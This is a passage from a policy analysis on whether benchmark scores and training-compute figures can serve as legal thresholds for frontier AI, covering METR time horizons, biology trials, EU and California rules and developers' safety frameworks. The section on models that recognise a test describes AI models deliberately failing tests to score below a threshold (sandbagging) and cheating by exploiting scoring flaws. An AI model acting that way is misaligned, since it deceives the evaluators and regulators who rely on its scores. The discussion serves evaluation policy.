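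Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with poor prompts, so the trial's reassuring result may be out of date. A law written in mid-2025 that imposed safeguards on any model with expert-level virology scores would have covered models that had not been shown to help novices in the lab. By late 2026 the same law might well have been right. If the safeguards took a year to build, it would be hard to call the law's coverage of the 2025 models a false alarm.

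Repeating the trial for each new model is unrealistic. A METR researcher who helped run it reported that it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year (METR, 2026). Developers released four frontier models while it was running. The researcher suggests holding a trial about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model in between. This seems the most practical way to establish what a benchmark score means in the real world, at least for models that a company can still restrict after release, which it cannot do once a model's parameters are public.

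Even a large trial would cover only one danger. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and its supplies, and split the work into separate tasks, so their success rates do not apply to someone starting from nothing. They also warn against treating the results as a worst case. A state programme, or a team of trained biologists with specialised AI tools, might gain far more or far less from AI than an undergraduate does.

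The gap between test results and performance at work is also wide outside biology. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its own capabilities index. This is only one employer's standard, but the result gives reason to doubt that economic or scientific ability can be inferred directly from an index.

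### How far METR can see

An upper bound is harder to establish than a score, because evaluators have to rule out better results than the ones they got. Seah and colleagues found that extra text soon stopped helping their two models, which is useful evidence but rules out only further improvement from adding text. UK AISI wrote in its 2024 essay *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had a long way to go before it could say its tests came close to what a determined user could achieve.

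METR's time horizons are the most closely studied attempt to measure the limits of what AI agents can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR has each model attempt more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. (Its 2024 protocol sorted tasks into levels instead.) For a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

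P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half.

METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out less than three months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. As the newsletter Understanding AI explained, METR needs tasks that a model can't do in order to measure the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks.

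The top of that interval is about 12.5 times the bottom. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, the interval covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly 15 months of progress. Under a law with a 24-hour threshold, a regulator could not show with confidence that Opus 4.6 was above the threshold, nor could Anthropic show that it was below.

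Part of the uncertainty comes from choices about how to analyze the results. METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives in March, when Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model it had measured.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Fit a different kind of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
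| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but anything from 0% to 60% is plausible |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |

METR still thinks its choice of tasks matters more than any of these. In another test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length. A law cannot sensibly use a score that goes down when a model improves. METR could largely avoid the problem by giving all models' curves the same slope, which also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the other curves it tried.

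The human completion times that METR uses as units are uncertain too, because they come from small numbers of people and, for some tasks, from an estimate alone. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that is about five months of progress. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better for measuring how fast models are improving than for measuring how capable one model is, which is what a fixed threshold depends on.

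Equal steps on the scale may not mean equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislature could not get a year's warning before a model reached a dangerous level just by setting the threshold a fixed multiple below that level.

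In May 2026, METR put a notice on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as getting harder to measure.

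None of these intervals allows for better elicitation, so a model's true limit could be higher than the top of its interval.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested can also fail deliberately, so that its true ability lies outside the interval. In 2024 UK AISI treated this as a concern for the future. Bengio and colleagues reported that models have since recognised tests more often.

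Suppose a model can solve 70% of the tasks in a test, but recognises a quarter of the tasks as part of a test and deliberately fails them. It would score 52.5%, below a legal threshold of 60%.

Researchers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, but this count is a minimum because a model may recognise a test without writing so. They can also make the test more realistic and see whether the score changes. A change may be due to recognition, but an unchanged score doesn't rule it out, because the model may have recognised both versions. Recent models clearly do recognise tests often, but it is much less clear how much this lowers their scores for dangerous abilities. Until someone can measure the effect, regulators cannot correct a low score for it. A high score is harder to fake, because the model has to actually complete the task, such as breaking into a computer.

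A model can sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. METR uses software to search its results for cheating, then has several people review the suspicious cases and correct the scores. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it also means that a score the law might treat as mechanical depends partly on human judgement. If a model landed just over the threshold because a reviewer accepted three disputed successes, its developer would want to see the transcripts.

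### How long tests last

The best score on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. After only 14 months, the test could measure little further improvement, and a legislature might need two years to replace it.

METR ran out of sufficiently long tasks sooner. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The notice about measurements above 16 hours appeared on 8 May, just over three months later. A threshold of 4 hours would have remained usable, because METR could still show that the newest models were past it, but METR could not have reliably measured whether a model had reached a threshold of 40 hours.

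Forecasts have given test-writers little warning of capability gains. *Think Fast* uses 37 benchmarks to measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's new model at between 8 minutes and an hour. The same paper reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for the earlier GPT-5.5.

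A government could easily afford to replace tests regularly. The METR researcher who worked on the laboratory trial put the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. Even at the higher price, a new benchmark every 14 months would cost about $2.5 million a year. Making sure that a score on the new test means the same as a score on the old one is harder. Evaluators can run both on the same models for a while, but only if they finish the new test before the old one stops working.

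### Differences between fields

None of the four fields in the table meets all the conditions. The judgements are rough, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Field | Laboratories agree | Score predicts the harm | Upper bound | Test lasts long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Partly. Most settings had small effects on two models | Partly. Tasks resemble real attacks but leave out important skills | No, except for some kinds of extra effort on weaker models | No. The best models have outgrown routine tests |
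| Biology | Untested at the bench, where there has been one large trial | No for mid-2025 models, unknown for current ones | Only a rough one, for novices using mid-2025 models | No. Models pass most benchmarks within months |
| Automated AI research | No. Outsiders cannot see most of the key evidence | Partly for checkable tasks, no for judgement | No. METR's intervals are very wide | No. METR's enlarged suite lasted about three months |
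| General ability | Yes on simple tests with a shared procedure | Not for real work | No | About 14 months in the best-documented case |

Hacking evaluations come closest to supporting a threshold. A computer can check whether an attack succeeded, laboratories can run the same task thousands of times, and evaluators can build realistic networks without hurting anyone. The main gap in validity is that an evaluation may not cover every kind of hacking. UK AISI found that performance varied greatly between kinds, so a model that does badly in one may still be dangerous in another. A law could name several kinds and apply when a model scores high in any of them, but this would cause more false alarms.

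Biology has better evidence about validity than any other field, even though that evidence was unfavourable to the benchmarks. Researchers now know roughly how often novices succeed without AI, a previously disputed figure, so they can make the next trial large enough to detect a doubling of that rate. If current models produce a clear effect, evaluators could look for benchmark scores that separate them from the models of 2025. Two trials would still be weak evidence for setting a threshold in statute, but four or five trials on models of different strength would begin to show whether harm rises with benchmark scores.

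Automated AI research is the hardest capability to evaluate reliably. The tasks that matter most, such as choosing a good research direction, have no answer key and may take months to judge. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was probably already speeding up the company's research a good deal. Models could therefore have scored low on a test of research judgement while having a large effect in practice.

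METR reached that finding by examining Anthropic's records and talking to its researchers, which avoids the problem of artificial tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the estimate at about twice the earlier rate of progress, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A legal threshold set at a doubling would fall in the middle of that range. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure what to make of it. Another laboratory would need the same access to repeat the assessment.

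General ability is the easiest to measure consistently, but it is the least useful for setting a threshold for a particular danger. It suits a law that only requires ranking models, such as the EU's rule on high-impact capabilities, because a benchmark used for ranking doesn't have to predict harm.

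## How well training compute works as a substitute, and for how long

Training compute also roughly ranks models by capability, and a developer can calculate it before the model exists. As long as compute thresholds still cover the models that deserve attention, governments lose little by waiting for better evaluations. Waiting becomes risky once dangerous models appear below the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

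### Estimating a training run

Developers can estimate training compute from the hardware they used, or from the size of the model and its training data. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla explain both methods in a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds*, which shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper of 2024. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

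C = n × s × t × u

Here n is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip, t is the training time in seconds and u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The other method needs only two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) that are active at each step, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

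Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13, or 3.8×10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, about 7% more. The hardware method starts from the 16,384 chips Meta used, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If we assume for illustration that they ran for 70 days at 40% utilisation, the total is 4.0×10^25 FLOP.

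Utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but not the utilisation would therefore have estimated the total at between 2.0×10^25 and 5.9×10^25. That whole range is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 models with enough published detail. This gap matters only near a legal threshold. If the two methods gave a developer estimates of 8.5×10^25 and 1.2×10^26, California's law would cover the developer only under the second. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures, but prefer the hardware figure for regulation because it reveals less about how a company builds its models.

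Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4×10^13 operations to search for each move and 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss 99.8% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the games were of little use for training any other model. They would exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is text one model writes to train another, if developers can reuse the data. But Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

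If a developer merges ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, the merged model's training compute could reasonably be counted as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The study suggests counting only the largest component by default, but notes that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. A change in the counting rules could therefore move a model across a legal threshold without any change in its abilities.

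### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler accept that tested capabilities and risk estimates are closer to what a regulator cares about, but they argue that a first filter has to work early and cheaply, and neither of those does. Compute is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can help to check it without seeing the model. Training with more compute also costs more, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

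An advantage of training compute is that it could alert regulators early. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final training run that its model will pass a threshold. Since such runs usually take two to four months, a regulator could have several months' notice before training ends.

The link between training compute and capability rests on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to predict text better as developers add compute. Epoch AI in effect tested this link by estimating models' training compute from their benchmark scores. For models whose true compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Errors of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5×10^25.

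Still, a factor of 2.2 is fairly good when the models that governments have to sort differ by factors of a hundred or more. However, Epoch AI got this result by calibrating on models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it did not apply the method to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Compute predicts ability well among models of one generation built in similar ways, but a legal threshold has to apply across generations, where the evidence is much weaker.

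Outside checks on reported compute are also still mostly hypothetical. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the AI Act nor President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set up an independent technical way to verify what developers report. A regulator could compare a company's two estimates, question its cloud provider, protect whistleblowers and investigate any model that performs suspiciously well for its declared compute. Such an investigation would probably expose a developer that reported a tenth of the true figure, but it would not expose one that reported two thirds.

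### What a FLOP count misses

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds do not account for what people can get out of a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. They consider a crude measure acceptable if it is used only to decide which models to examine more closely.

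Using compute as a filter answers the complaint that it is a poor basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the link between compute and capability is unstable, since a filter also fails if dangerous models fall below its threshold. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to erode that link gradually, which would leave regulators time to adjust.

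Reasoning models made the change less gradual. Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original compute, which it estimates at 3.8×10^25 operations. The total would then have risen to less than 4.2×10^25, too small an increase for any legal compute threshold to detect.

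Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. They found that later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case for a general model. They also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their advice was practical in 2024 but is harder to defend now. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reasoning training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

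The EU and California both count reasoning training toward their compute thresholds, which partly answers the criticism of those thresholds. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. As companies use more compute for reasoning training, more of their models cross the thresholds. The thresholds are least reliable just after the discovery of a technique that needs little compute, before companies have scaled it up.

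Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", is harder to fix. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the same ratio held at the frontier, a student of a model trained with 10^26 operations would need 3×10^24, which is below both thresholds. DistilBERT is an early and much simpler model, so the ratio may well not carry over. The law also already covers most of the companies with the best teachers, even when a particular student falls below the thresholds. The gap is more serious when one company trains a student on another company's model.

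Training compute also excludes the compute that people spend on a model after release. Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons for longer, though this is an illustration without measurements behind it. Ansari also says that existing thresholds do not address inference, the running of a trained model. This is true of use after release but slightly too strong overall, because Recital 111 counts the generation of synthetic data, which is inference. A model's compute total stays the same when a user gives it a web browser and a programming environment, though both can greatly extend what it can do.

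Heavy use costs money every time, which limits some attackers. But a state or a large criminal group could pay, so the expense does little to prevent the worst cases.

Training compute can also overstate a model's capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. This kind of mistake does little harm when compute is used as a filter, because it only leads a regulator to look closely at a model that turns out to be less capable than its size suggested.

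Ansari, Epoch AI, and Heim and Koessler reach more similar conclusions than their arguments suggest, and none of them has a better measure than training compute for initial screening. Ansari calls compute thresholds useful for that purpose but insufficient alone. Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in models with the highest compute spending, but warns that updating the threshold periodically will probably not be enough because the training process is changing.

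### How many models are above the lines

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out 22 more. It put only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6×10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5×10^26) above 10^26. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had built 19 of the 33, and the list includes only twelve developers, not including DeepSeek.

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so these counts rest on rough estimates. Epoch AI grades the figures in its database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If a figure of 10^26 is accurate only to within a factor of 30, the true value could be anywhere from 3×10^24 to 3×10^27, a range that includes both legal thresholds. Regulators should be able to get much more accurate figures, since they can ask for the company's own records.

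The Epoch AI list ends in mid-2025, so figures for later dates are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated from trends in investment, hardware and the number of models released each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast the number of models above the European threshold.

| Source | Line | Date | Models above the line |
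|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2026 | About 10 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30, with scenarios of 10 and 80 |
| Interpolation between Epoch AI's figures | 10^26 | End of 2028 | About 120 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235, with scenarios of 61 and 528 |

The interpolation assumes a steady growth rate between 2027 and 2030. Every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25, so the two forecasts for the end of 2028 can both be right only if well over 120 models exceed 10^25 by then. Epoch AI counted only notable models, such as those that set a record or attract many users, and counted all versions built on one training run as one model. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

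A large number of models above the compute threshold would strain a regulator before it undermined compute as a measure. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one model per person if there are 33 models, and three to nine per person if there are 103 to 306, though many of the older models would need little attention.

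### The argument over 10^25

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year, or having it adjust automatically to stay at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

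On Epoch AI's figures, a fixed line of 10^26 would not have met that aim for long. In mid-2025, it would have covered two of the models with compute estimates. The forecast count passes 10 at the start of 2026 and would reach 20 by about August if it triples over the year. A line set at a tenth of the largest run would do better. In Epoch AI's median projection, it covers only 11 notable models a year in 2030.

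There are good reasons to move the compute threshold in either direction. It should rise if the regulator has limited staff or society gets better at coping with a given capability. But as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a government worried about that capability should lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues ask whether the aim is to anticipate new capabilities or to cover every model with a certain capability. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests the first aim and therefore a higher threshold, but many people who worry about biological weapons have the second aim in mind.

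As of July 2026, the Commission had not raised the threshold from 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi reported for MLex in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). There is a case for delay, since companies want to know in advance which rules apply to them, and a provider can already contest the classification of a particular model.

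A similar dispute reached Washington in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that the venture capitalist David Sacks objected to a draft bill by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks expected the bill eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold would plausibly cover more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper every year. That is a reason to update the number or add a second test of company size, as California did with its revenue threshold.

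### Triggers based on the company

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy sorts possible triggers by what they measure: the developer, the cost of the model, its capabilities, or its effects in the world. It describes training compute as the most attractive cost measure for now, but one that for most purposes works best in combination with others. The four kinds of trigger differ most in when they can be measured.

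| What the trigger measures | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yearly revenue or research spending | Before training | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Shortly before training | Misses distilled and unusually efficient models |
| Capability | Score on a hacking test | After training | No test yet meets the four conditions |
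| Effects | Number of users | After release | Too late for a danger that begins with the first misuse |

Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations, or the riskiest uses of AI, to avoid the problem of defining compute. A law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing AI, whichever models it trains. The regulator would not need to decide whether a teacher model's compute counts towards its student's total, or whether ten merged models count as one. The duties would also cover small models and models that a company uses only internally.

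A company-based trigger also makes the forecast counts less worrying. Twelve developers are far easier to supervise than 33 models, and the number of developers will probably grow more slowly because each leading company releases several models a year. California's revenue threshold is partly such a trigger, but it applies only to companies that the state's compute threshold already covers. A revenue threshold can also miss a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing, while a threshold based on research spending would cover it.

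A threshold based on a company's revenue or spending would miss a small firm that distils someone else's model. It therefore shares the central weakness of a compute threshold, because both rely on dangerous abilities being expensive to produce. A firm's size also does not show what any of its models can do, so a regulator would still need evaluations to decide on safeguards. The later proposals to use an index of benchmarks are meant to address this problem.

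### How long the filter can last

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says training thresholds stay effective only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training, in which developers spread one run across many small clusters, threatens the first condition. It matters less for the EU and California, whose laws count total training compute wherever the chips are, although it would make an undeclared run harder to find.

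The second condition will probably fail first, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of when. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with C operations, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor g every year. It drops below a legal line L after

t = log(C / L) / log(g)

years. The table takes C as 5×10^26, roughly the size of Grok-3, and tries two illustrative values of g. The moving line starts at 5×10^25, a tenth of the largest run, and rises 4.6-fold a year, the rate of growth in Epoch AI's median projection.

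| Legal line | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 43 months | 20 months |
| Fixed at 10^26 | 18 months | 8 months |
| A tenth of the largest run | 11 months | 7 months |

A moving compute threshold best keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it is also the quickest to stop covering models with a known dangerous capability. That is acceptable if the purpose is to learn what the newest models can do, but it would be a poor choice for deciding which models need protection against misuse. A law could use both a moving threshold for intensive evaluation and a low fixed one for notification and basic tests.

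Compute should remain useful for identifying the companies at the frontier until about 2030, provided that governments adjust the threshold or combine it with a measure of company size. It will stop being a useful sign that smaller models are safe much sooner. Suppose an ability worth regulating first appeared in mid-2025 in a model trained with 1.5×10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Claude Opus 4. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for that ability would have fallen below California's threshold within about four months and would fall below Europe's in late 2027. With a tenfold yearly gain, it would fall below Europe's threshold around fourteen months after the first model, a date that has already passed or soon will. Distillation could make any of these dates earlier.

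The downside of waiting for better evaluations therefore depends on the compute threshold. At 10^25, waiting mostly means extra paperwork and staff time for the EU, which it can probably tolerate for another year or so if efficiency improves at the slower rate. At 10^26, some models with abilities that worried developers in 2025 may already fall outside the law, so nobody has to test them before release.

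## Developers' own thresholds in practice

AI companies have promised to use their own capability thresholds to catch dangerous models, including those that compute thresholds miss. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within a few months. Legislators therefore have about three years of evidence on what happens when people must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common kind in such documents, but lists how to determine when a model has crossed one as an open question.

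### One capability, three definitions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI that takes over or greatly speeds up AI research. They worry that every other dangerous ability could then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold based on a doubling in the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has separate thresholds for automation and acceleration.

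| Company and level | What crosses the threshold | Numbers in it | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or the company can "observe or expect" double the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | At most five times the human cost, or twice the rate | What counts as replacement, how fast progress will be, and what caused it |
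| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gets help worth a "mid-career research engineer" | None, apart from a 2024 baseline | How much such help is worth |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | One fifth | What counts as superhuman, and as a generation |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | None | What counts as doing the work |
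| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of a model leaves AI progress "substantially accelerating" | None | How much is substantial |

If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three companies for six months, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, OpenAI would still be well short of a fivefold speed-up, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a doubling is "substantial". Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. The firm put the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30%. An outsider cannot tell from the card whether Google's research has sped up less than Anthropic's or whether Google requires a larger speed-up before calling it substantial.

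Anthropic's doubling is the clearest number in the table, but the company had to correct its wording. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this was unclear, and in April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate at which models improve, not researchers' productivity.

These thresholds are very different. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

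*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so it rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. In this model, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithmic progress √2, or 1.41, times as fast, and overall progress only (1 + 1.41) / 2 = 1.21 times as fast. The February wording could therefore have meant a threshold at about 1.2 times the old pace or at 2 times.

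### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic's original policy matched each capability threshold with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. A model would reach one of the ASL-3 thresholds if it could give people with basic technical training real help with chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter protection against theft of the model.

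Anthropic (2026) later described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results were not enough to show that the risk was high either. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were ambiguous too.

Whether a statute would have required these safeguards in May 2025 depends on where it placed the burden of proof. Anthropic would not have had to adopt them under a law that required safeguards only once a test showed that a model had crossed the threshold, but a law that required them until the developer showed that the model was below it would have required roughly what Anthropic did. Even if the model was below the threshold, the safeguards would have been fairly inexpensive, since Anthropic reports that it implemented ASL-3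 at reasonable cost.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

That uncertainty was one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy in February 2026. The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act as well. But a company has a weak case for asking others to adopt expensive safeguards if it is unsure whether its own model is dangerous. Anthropic found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than expected and wrote that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers".

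Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting its higher safety levels on its own as reasons for the rewrite. For example, the research organisation RAND considers its own top standard for protecting a model's parameters currently impossible to meet. These obstacles would have remained even with perfect tests, so the rewrite only partly reflects problems with evaluations.

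In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy keeps capability thresholds, but at each one Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is under control. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A sceptic would point out that the company gave up its firmest commitments as its models approached the levels where they would be hardest to keep. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old structure by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

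The February rewrite was one of eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, at least four of which changed a capability threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two. After the rewrite, it clarified the research threshold in April 2026 and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Anthropic also changed the required safeguards. For instance, in the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard had to cover.

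Anthropic also had trouble with a numerical safety buffer. Its first policy required evaluations to include a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model. In October 2024, the company reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late and left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. It judged that these problems posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that teams would not rush evaluations.

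In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz takes the thresholds seriously but no longer literally. Mowshowitz expects a company to reword a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it hasn't. Mowshowitz also objects that the May revision on novel weapons covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to the same weapon.

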